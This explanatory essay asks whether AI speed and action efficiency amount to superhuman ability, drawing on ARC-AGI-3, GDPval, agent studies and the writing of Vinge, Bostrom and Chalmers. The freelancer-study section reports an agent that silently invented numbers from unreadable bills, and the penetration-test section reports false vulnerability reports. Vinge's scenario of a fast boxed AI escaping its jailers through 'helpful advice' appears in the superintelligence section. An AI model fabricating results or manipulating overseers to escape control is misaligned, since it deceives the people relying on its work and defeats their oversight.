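| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the run that scored 98.6%, with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. If the median successful player needs 40 actions, a reduction of that size leaves about 19.

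ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed human parity in action efficiency. It found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules. It had expected AI systems to need substantially more exploration than people, even in games they solved. But the foundation declines to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

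This is good evidence that Astra with the adapter is superhuman at these games, if we count actions and compare it with the median successful player. Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness doesn't support that claim. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the adapter run with reasoning effort set to "none" still beats the best Standard run by 34 points. A widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

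The adapter seems fairer than the Standard harness for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago without having to write it down. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, which is what ARC Prize uses it for.

Across the 167 combinations of game and effort setting solved in both harnesses, the adapter also cut total elapsed time by a factor of about 3.66 and tokens by 49% compared with the Standard harness. Neither saving counts towards the score, so the model would have got the same result if it had made the same moves at a quarter of the speed.

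OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the model reasoned less before each move when it kept its earlier reasoning, because it didn't have to work out the rules again each time. It also got better at learning from what it had already tried. Better memory can therefore save both moves and time, but only the saved moves improve the score.

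### Why count actions?

The foundation's paper defines intelligence as efficiency and lists several resources a player could economise on, including time, computation, data and exposure to risk. Its score counts only actions, partly because an action means the same thing for a person and a machine. Running a model on a faster chip therefore doesn't change its score.

The number of actions also measures how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) distinguishes exploration (finding out how the game works) from execution (carrying out a plan). A player who learns more from each move needs less exploration. StochasticGoose, the program that won the preview competition, took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. In one game it began with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing.

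A clock could easily make random play look clever. Random moves win the first level of one game about once in 355 attempts. If each attempt takes 50 moves and a computer makes 1,000 moves a second, 355 attempts take less than 18 seconds. Counting actions shows that the win took nearly 18,000 moves of trial and error.

Even so, the organisers of the preview competition needed a clock to keep runs manageable. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that they allowed eight hours and ten moves a second, shared across three games.

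### What the count leaves out

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that slow reasoning and computation outside the game don't count against an agent. An agent can write a simulation of a game, try thousands of moves in it, and then play only the best sequence. *Memento 3* (2026) confirms that building and running such a simulation adds nothing to the action count. ARC Prize saw Astra do something like this in a third harness, where it could run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes and another to predict where the guards would go. The human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, and ARC Prize says that the results from this harness describe the model and its tools together.

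Counting actions still has some value despite this objection, because a simulation is useful only if its rules are right. The agent has to learn those rules by playing the real game, so a low count means it learned them from little experience. But the count doesn't limit how long or how blindly the agent can search for a good plan. Two systems that learn the rules from the same amount of play can therefore get different scores because one does far more computation before each move.

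Computation also costs money. The 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, while a human participant cost about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. ARC Prize shows cost next to the score on its leaderboard, which helps, but price is a poor substitute for measuring time. Anthropic's fast mode, for instance, costs more and delivers the answer sooner.

momom2 objects to the formula itself, and argues that it punishes anything below human level too harshly and hides anything above it. ARC Prize's defence of the square is that a plain ratio would give half marks to a system that took twice as many actions as a person. That is a matter of taste, and a reader who has both the share of levels completed and the number of actions can apply a gentler penalty. The cap is a more serious problem for claims about superhuman play. Without it, using 51.7% fewer actions on a level would score about 429%. With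 it, that performance earns the same 115% as using 10% fewer.

The number of actions also depends on how a game presents information. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on five games that imitated public ARC-AGI-3 games but used short strings of text instead of grids. The model cleared every level, and people no longer needed fewer steps than it did. The same model had scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. The text games were not exact copies, partly because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests some of the extra actions came from trouble reading the grid rather than slow learning.

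*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts action counts as useful evidence of behaviour, but not as a definition of good reasoning. That seems right, because a careful player may use a few extra moves to check a guess, which is not unintelligent in a game where mistakes do little harm.

### Extra steps in office work

When an agent does office work, someone is usually waiting for the result, so time matters more than it does in a puzzle game. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) measured both steps and delays. For each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, the test of computer use, two computer science students worked out a minimal sequence of actions, often from answers on help forums. They checked each other's work and confirmed that every sequence completed its task.

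The researchers then scored 16 agents by

efficiency = average of (minimal steps / agent's steps), counting failed tasks as zero,

and reduced the result further if an agent wasted many steps on tasks it failed. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, they didn't square the ratio. The best agent completed 41.4% of the tasks but had an efficiency score of only 15.6%. The score fell to 9.6% when the minimal sequences combined actions that need only one look at the screen.

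Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Those figures are 41.4 divided by 15.6 and by 9.6, so they include the penalty for failed tasks and probably overstate the excess on successful ones. An earlier version of the study gave 1.4 to 2.7 times. The baseline is also much stricter than ARC Prize's because it assumes someone who already knows the answer, so an ordinary person doing the task for the first time would take extra steps too.

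The delays were far longer than the extra steps can explain. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which the researchers say should take a typical user less than 30 seconds. That is more than 24 times as long, so even if the agent took 4.3 times as many steps, most of the difference must come from how long each step took.

The researchers timed an agent called Agent S2 on 37 of the tasks. Planning the next step and reflecting on the last one took 75% to 94% of the total time, depending on the application. Taking screenshots and carrying out the clicks and keystrokes took at most about 5%. Steps also got slower as a task went on, eventually taking up to three times as long, because the model had to reread a longer history each time.

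These agents are old, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that above-human scores have been reported for several newer models on a revised version of OSWorld. The breakdown still shows that an action count is a poor guide to waiting time, because nearly all the delay came from the kind of work that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count. In the spreadsheet tasks, the minimal sequence averaged 13.2 actions but needed only 4.5 looks at the screen. An agent that planned once per look instead of once per action would make about a third as many calls to the model and finish much sooner, with the same number of actions.

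## Does a faster answer mean finished work sooner?

METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but someone still has to find out which tasks those are. If an AI system writes a report in three minutes, a person has to check it before anyone can rely on it, and has to write it again if it is wrong. The average time until the work is usable is

T = a + r + (1 − p) × h,

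where a is the time the AI system takes, r is the time a person needs to review the result, p is the chance that the result is good enough, and h is the time a person needs to do the job alone.

Suppose a job takes a person 120 minutes and an AI system 3, so the system is 40 times as fast. If review takes 30 minutes and a person has to redo the half of the results that are unusable, the job takes an average of 3 + 30 + 0.5 × 120 = 93 minutes. That is about 1.3 times as fast as the person working alone. An instant answer would save only 3 more minutes, while raising the share of usable results from 50% to 75% would save 30.

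Trying the AI first saves time only if p is greater than (a + r) / h, which is 27.5% here. If review took an hour, p would have to be above 52.5%.

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result and that a bad result is worthless. In practice, a reviewer may repair a poor draft in ten minutes, or may miss a mistake that later takes far more than two hours to deal with.

### From 90 times as fast to 1.1 times

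OpenAI made this calculation for real office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals in 44 occupations drew the test's tasks from their own jobs, which involve producing work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes per task on the 220 tasks in the analysis. Expert graders took an average of 109 minutes to compare the models' work with a professional's, and OpenAI used this as the review time.

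| Model | Model's work preferred | Raw speed compared with an expert | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Faster models saved less time. GPT-4o answered in just over a minute, but its work was so rarely good enough that an expert would have finished sooner without it. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so the formula gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the expert alone. Even if graders had always preferred GPT-5's work, the time spent on review would have limited the speedup to 404 / 113.5, or 3.6 times.

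In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, which takes (a + r) / p on average. This assumes every try has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this is too pessimistic about the models, because people would improve their instructions and review later versions faster. But the assumption can also be too optimistic. METR found tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, and on such a task each new try only adds another review.

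The result also depends heavily on what counts as good enough. In this calculation, a model succeeds only if graders prefer its work to an experienced professional's. Other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing work, most often as "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only 29% of the work that didn't win had to be redone, p would be about 82% and the gain about 2.2 times.

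The calculation also leaves out the time someone would spend reviewing the human expert's work, which makes the expert look faster. It favours GPT-5 by leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic. The experts estimated their own times, although other professionals checked the estimates.

The 1.12 figure is calculated, because nobody timed experts working in this way. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded times for experts who did the same 220 tasks with AI, including the time they spent writing prompts, waiting for the AI, and reviewing and correcting its output. On a weighted average, they took about 23% less time than experts without AI, so they finished about 1.3 times as fast. That is close to the calculated gains for GPT-5, though these experts could combine their own work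 with the AI's.

AI assistance probably also improved the experts' work. GLM 5.2, a newer model working alone, matched or beat the AI-assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. Where it matched the assisted experts, it took about 84% less time, but that figure excludes its failures and the time needed to identify them. An AI judge graded the work and agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

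### Fast work that takes long to check

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recorded 48 hired freelancers and four AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Manus, doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

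Some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare every number with the bills, which is most of the original job. When r is nearly as large as h, even a very reliable agent saves almost no time.

The freelancers could use any tools, and they used AI in about a quarter of their recordings. Those who used it for a single step, such as collecting design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result.

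The slowdown is weak evidence because it comes from very few people. Freelancers used AI in about 12 of the 48 recordings, and about nine of those used it for single steps, which leaves about three. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suggest that those who handed everything over to it tended to have less expertise. The agents' large advantage in raw speed is better supported, though it comes from 2025 models and only 16 tasks.

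### Ten working hours each

In a penetration test, security professionals search an organisation's computers for weaknesses, with its permission. A Stanford-led team compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team matched the two sides' time.

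The people had access for four days and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only what it found in the first ten. This roughly equalises working time but not wall-clock time, because an agent doesn't need to sleep and can finish its ten hours on the first day. The count of human hours also left out some work, because the top-ranked professional did a good deal of preparation before receiving the computer that recorded the test.

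ARTEMIS also fits more work into ten hours than a person does, because it can start *sub-agents* that follow different leads at the same time. At most eight ran at once, and the average was 2.82. If that average held throughout, the sub-agents did about 28 hours of work in ten hours. People followed one lead at a time, and one of them noticed a real weakness but never went back to it.

One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. It reported 11 weaknesses, of which nine were real. A cheaper version also reported 11, but only six were real, and it beat five of the ten people. Eight of the people made no false reports. The paper's summary compares $18 an hour with $60 for a professional, but $18 was the cost of the cheaper version, and the one that came second cost $59 an hour.

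Neither the ten hours nor these costs include the time people spent sorting real reports from false ones. ARTEMIS had a component that checked its reports before submitting them, but the false ones got past it. Stopping early didn't help Codex, an OpenAI agent, which declared itself finished after less than 20 minutes and beat only two of the people.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can compete with professionals over ten working hours on a real network. The sample was too small for Lin and colleagues to test the differences statistically. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and the results can't show who would be ahead after that long.

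### Twice the code changes, 30% more releases

Work in a company usually has to pass through several people before it is finished. A programmer submits a change to the software as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

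Of the 802 developers in the data, 564 were active for at least three months. In this group, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a control. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46.

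Developers decided when to start using AI and how much to use it, so other changes in their habits may explain part of the gain. Two alternative methods estimated the average effect of starting to use AI at only 14% to 18%, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company had set no limit on spending for AI tools.

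The extra pull requests doubled each reviewer's workload, because the company's total tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

The company therefore gained speed partly by giving less human attention to each change, which lowered r in the formula. Whether this really saved work depends on how many bad changes got through. Reassuringly, developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but this measure would miss faults that take months to appear. Fast merging doesn't necessarily mean fast checking in open-source projects either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written with AI help received no outside review or comment.

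Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what happens after the code is written. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, since developers in the same year might be using AI without the researchers knowing. For all the tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, they estimate these effects:

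| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. More new apps also appeared across four app marketplaces, but usage of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

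Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, if one stage produces A times as much and people put the same effort into the next, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the one before. The exponents come from their estimate that human effort and AI output are poor substitutes for each other. With θ = 0.5, doubling the first stage's output raises the next stage's by 21%, and even unlimited output raises it by only 26%.

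The pattern in the table fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. AI tools may simply write longer code, so 17 times as many lines need not be 17 times as much work. Each release may also contain more than it used to, and the study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. It also leaves out software that companies build for internal use. The comparison with the previous year might reflect changes unrelated to AI, though the study checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that the increase in code written greatly overstates the increase in software that reaches users.

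### When a program can do the checking

Speed matters much more when a program can check the results. Take the job that needs 120 minutes of human work and 3 minutes of AI time, and suppose a program can check each result in one minute. The AI can then retry until a result passes, without anyone reviewing the failures. If every try has the same chance p of success, this takes (3 + 1) / p minutes on average.

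| Chance that a try succeeds | A person checks one try (30 minutes) | A program checks every try (1 minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10% | 141 minutes | 40 minutes |

A person needs two hours for the job. With an AI system that succeeds 10% of the time, the job takes 141 minutes if a person checks the system's work, but 40 minutes if a program does. Making the system ten times as fast would cut the 141 minutes only to 138, but the 40 minutes to 13. Extra tries can also improve the result. The original system can make 30 tries in two hours, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

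However, this works only if the checker is very accurate. Suppose it passes every good result but also one bad result in ten. At a 10% success rate, only 53% of the results that pass are good, so a person has to review them after all. On average, finding a result that passes takes 21 minutes, reviewing it takes 30, and redoing the bad ones adds 57. The total is 108 minutes, hardly better than the 120 minutes without AI.

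Automatic checks for office work are still far from that accurate. OpenAI's automatic grader for *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, though the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Still, when OpenAI told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. But black squares are easy to see, and looking at a page doesn't show whether the numbers on it are right.

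## Would a human-level system that ran much faster be superhuman?

In *GDPval*, even an instant answer would have saved little time, because an expert still had to check it. Speed would matter more for a machine whose work needed no more checking than a good colleague's. Philosophers and futurists have long discussed a machine that thinks as well as a person but thousands or millions of times as fast. They disagree about whether such a machine would be more intelligent than people or just quicker.

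### A dog with a thousand years to think

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asks whether people could safely lock up a superhuman machine. He imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so a year of the prisoner's thought takes 32 seconds for the jailers. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also let the prisoner escape.

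Vinge calls a human-level mind that runs much faster *weakly superhuman*. *Strong superhumanity* would take more than speed, though he finds it hard to describe precisely. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He clearly doubts it, but allows that rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result. So in his view, a fast human-level mind could outwit the people confining it and still never have some of the thoughts that a better mind would have.

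The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them roughly as follows:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that they can divide up.
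- **Quality superintelligence** does intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all.

The guide compares this to baking, where a better baker might work faster, make more cakes, or make better ones. It also argues that a fast mind can usually do anything a comparable group can, because it doesn't have to divide the task or pass messages. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. But a group can bring together people who know different things.

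It matters whose mind is sped up. Bostrom's definition requires the system to do everything "a human intellect" can do, while Pablo's online forum entry, *Speed superintelligence*, refers to "a typical human mind". A typical mind run fast might still fail at problems that the best mathematicians solve.

Bostrom's examples use very large speed-ups. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his claim that a simulated brain running 10,000 times as fast as a biological one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic holds up, since a four-hour afternoon at the lower speed would contain 40,000 hours of thought. Bostrom adds that the fast mind would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter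 to a mind running 10,000 times as fast, but the world would still seem extremely slow.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that a system that becomes faster, with no other relevant change, has not become more intelligent. He makes this assumption to simplify his argument and doesn't try to prove it. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, so under this assumption a copy of an average person's mind would never become AI+, however fast it ran.

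He also separates two kinds of runaway progress. In a *speed explosion*, human-level AI systems design faster computers and then run on them. If doubling computer speed takes two years of design work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time the speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. In an *intelligence explosion*, each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, but Chalmers thinks they would work particularly well together. If each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, ten generations would take just under four years. The tenth would be 1,024 times as fast as the original and about 2.6 times as intelligent, assuming that intelligence can be measured on such a scale.

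### Milestones that include a speed

Some forecasters' definitions of superhuman AI include speed. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a milestone called the "superhuman coder", a system that completes the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The speed requirement applies to finishing tasks, so a high token rate alone isn't enough.

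At a company with 100 research engineers, 3,000 copies of a system that matched the best engineer and worked 30 times as fast could do as much coding as 90,000 such engineers, if the work could be divided perfectly. This would combine what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence, although a 30-fold speed-up is small by his standards. None of the copies would have to write code that a person couldn't write.

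In December 2025, the group switched to a milestone called the "automated coder", a system that has to replace a company's whole coding staff without slowing the project down. This requirement applies to the speed of the project, not of each copy of the system, so a slower system could qualify if more copies ran at once.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, includes both quality and speed in his description of "powerful AI". The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It runs in millions of copies, and each one takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based that range on how fast the models of the time read and wrote, and he used it again in a January 2026 essay. He notes that the physical world, or the software the system uses, may respond too slowly for it to work at that speed.

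### Can enough speed make up for quality?

Sometimes people can't solve a problem only because they don't have enough time. A human-level system running at 10,000 times human speed could do a century of thinking in less than four days. If an encrypted message had to be read within four days, and a good codebreaker would need a century to crack it, the system could crack it in time, which no human codebreaker of the same ability could do.

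A human lifetime also limits how much work one person can do. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 45 years works 90,000 hours in total. A human-level system running 10,000 times as fast would do that much work in nine hours. No person could solve a problem alone if it took one mind 300 years. People get around this by writing down what they learn and training successors, but each successor has to spend years catching up.

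A stronger claim is that enough speed removes the difference in quality. In *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough. He pointed out that a person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can act as a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. If a smarter mind is a program, a person could work through it by hand. In a later discussion of his book, *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* asks whether quality superintelligence would then be anything more than a radical increase in speed.

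This argument at least suggests why Vinge's dog may be a poor analogy for people. A dog can't follow written instructions, so extra time would not let it run someone else's program.

But a person who did one operation a second would need about 3,200 years to produce one token of a language model's output, based on Erdil's figure of at least 10¹¹ operations per token. At a million times that speed, the person would still need 28 hours per token, or more than a year for a 400-token page.

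The person also needs a program to follow. Someone who worked through a chess program's calculations by hand could play brilliantly without understanding the moves, because the skill is in the program. If nobody has written the program, the fast mind has to invent it, and the argument doesn't show that an ordinary mind could. In *Re: Genius dogs*, Yudkowsky (1997) replied to Bostrom that the answer depends on what "intelligence" means. A brain sped up enough is a superintelligence if the word means raw computing power, but not if it means what Yudkowsky called "smartness".

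More time may also stop helping. Vinge writes that a mind whose capacity never grows would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. He was discussing immortality, but a mind running a million times as fast would do 3,000 years of thinking in about 26 hours.

There is little direct evidence, since nobody has measured one person's progress on a problem over even a century. PaperBench showed that extra time can help people more than it helps a model, but it stopped at 48 hours, which is far too short to show what happens over centuries.

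The history of science may also offer evidence. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated from four lists of major advances that the number per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed poor organisation, because scientists can't keep up with everything others publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A single fast mind would avoid much of the organisational problem, but the remaining discoveries would still be harder to make. The estimate is rough, and the participants admitted that the data fitted several explanations.

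Bostrom gives another reason the difference in form may not last. Any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so a fast mind might build a smarter one. He says the same of present-day humanity, provided that people can eventually create a superintelligence at all, but a fast mind would probably do so much sooner.

Speed seems able to substitute for better thinking when a problem can be solved by steady work, such as checking a long list of cases. It is much less clearly useful when a problem needs an idea the system cannot form. People may not know which kind of problem they have until someone solves it.

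### Thirty times faster, but eight times sooner

Even when thinking is all that a fast mind does better, most projects also involve waiting. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about the limits of using many processors, and *Amdahl's law* now bears his name. If a fraction f of a project's time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

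1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for experiments, so f is 0.9. If the thinking becomes 30 times as fast, it takes 3 weeks, and the project takes 13 weeks, which is 7.7 times as fast. If the thinking were instant, the project would still take 10 weeks.

| Speed of thinking (s) | Half the time is thinking | 90% is thinking | 99% is thinking |
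|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 5.3× | 9.2× |
| 30× | 1.9× | 7.7× | 23× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 9.2× | 50× |
| 10,000× | 2.0× | 10× | 99× |

Going from 100 to 10,000 times human speed makes almost no difference to how long a project takes unless nearly all of the work is thinking. Bostrom's example of a fast system that writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon would have to be in a subject like mathematics or philosophy. If the thesis were in biology and required mice to age for a year, the system would still have to wait for them.

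Experiments are the clearest example of work that is hard to speed up. A physicist in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion described how research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had become harder. For an early paper that contributed to a Nobel Prize, researchers needed a sheet with a few wires attached. Later experiments required two very clean sheets with another material between them and wires in exact positions, and the surface underneath had to be removed. Faster thinking could improve the plans for these experiments, but someone would still have to make the sheets.

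A faster system would also have to wait for people to review code or take part in medical trials. Computation can be just as slow if each step depends on the one before. To a mind running 30 times as fast as a person, a three-month training run would seem to last seven and a half years. At a million times human speed, even a message sent at the speed of light to the other side of the Earth would seem to take about 18 hours.

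Forecasters who expect rapid progress do take such delays into account. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that its superhuman coder, despite being 30 times as fast, would make AI research as a whole only about five times as fast.

Defenders of larger speed-ups reply that f can change. Amdahl's law assumes that the project keeps the same steps, but a fast mind could spend years of its own time designing a better experiment. In the 100-week project, faster thinking alone reduces the total to 13 weeks. Halving the wait as well would reduce it to 8, making the project 12.5 times as fast as the original. A laboratory could also run experiments in parallel. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might work mainly with digital objects, or use tiny machines, which can move faster than human limbs.

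Simulation could make some experiments unnecessary. Vinge argues that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out ideas in their heads, while natural selection tests designs by letting animals live or die. He expects machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds to be as different from people as people are from other animals. This is in tension with his dog example, because here he attributes a change that large to faster simulation alone.

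These replies are strongest where researchers understand a system well enough to simulate it, as in chip design. They are weaker in medicine, where a drug's effect on five-year survival takes five years to observe unless an earlier measurement reliably predicts it. Showing that the measurement is reliable also takes time. Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but thinks it will find ways around many of them over time.

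The speed explosion depends on the same assumption. Suppose that 10% of each two-year design cycle is work that doesn't get faster, such as building a chip factory. Every doubling then takes at least 0.2 years. Ten doublings take 5.6 years instead of 4, and thirty take 9.6. Speed still grows very rapidly, but it no longer becomes infinite after four years.

### Better than people, but slower

The opposite case is a system that is smarter than any person but much slower. Such a system would be AI+ under Chalmers's definition, because he treats speed as separate from intelligence. It would not be a quality superintelligence under Bostrom's, which requires a system to be at least as fast as a human mind. Vinge briefly considered a human-equivalent mind built on weak hardware, which would be "literally slow", but thought the possibility far-fetched.

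Bostrom made a similar judgement about the scientific community in an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The community can do things that no individual can, but he did not count it as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it.

The discussion below Erdil's post on processor speeds mainly used chess as an example. The participant who claimed that AI is always far faster could think of no system that was superhuman but slow, except possibly in correspondence chess, where players may have days for each move. Erdil replied that such systems were easy to find. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but needed a supercomputer. Chess programs on ordinary computers were clearly weaker at normal speed, though he thought they could have matched the top players with far more time per move.

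The other participant objected that extra time would have helped people more than machines. A strong player examines a few promising lines in depth, while the programs of the time spent much of their search on poor ones. An ordinary computer might also run out of memory before it could use the extra time. A third participant pointed out that Erdil was giving extra time only to the machine, while his critic was giving it to both sides.

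If only the machine gets more time, chess became "superhuman-but-slow" as soon as someone described a program that searches every possible continuation. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and examining each of them once at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years. A completed search plays perfectly, so people given the same amount of time could at best match it. The participant who defended human players argued that they would still play better, which may be true if the search stops early.

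Erdil also suggested that machines seem faster at everything they can do because people don't say that AI can do a task until it beats top humans under normal conditions, and by then it is usually fast. For example, nobody announced that AI could play Go when programs were only as strong as a good amateur, although the same programs might have played superbly with vastly more time.

This probably explains much of the pattern, but people sometimes give slow machines credit. AlphaProof spent up to three days on Olympiad problems in 2024, and Google DeepMind still presented the result as equal to a silver medal.

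A slow stage may also be easy to overlook because it ends quickly. Erdil thought it plausible that the extra computation machines need to match top people falls steeply as they approach human level, so they soon go from much slower than people to much faster. Another participant noted that better computers alone have greatly sped up any task machines could do slowly 20 years ago. If speed doubles every two years, a system that starts 1,000 times slower than a person catches up in about 20 years. In Olympiad mathematics, other AI systems took one year to beat AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2's combined score within the students' time limit.
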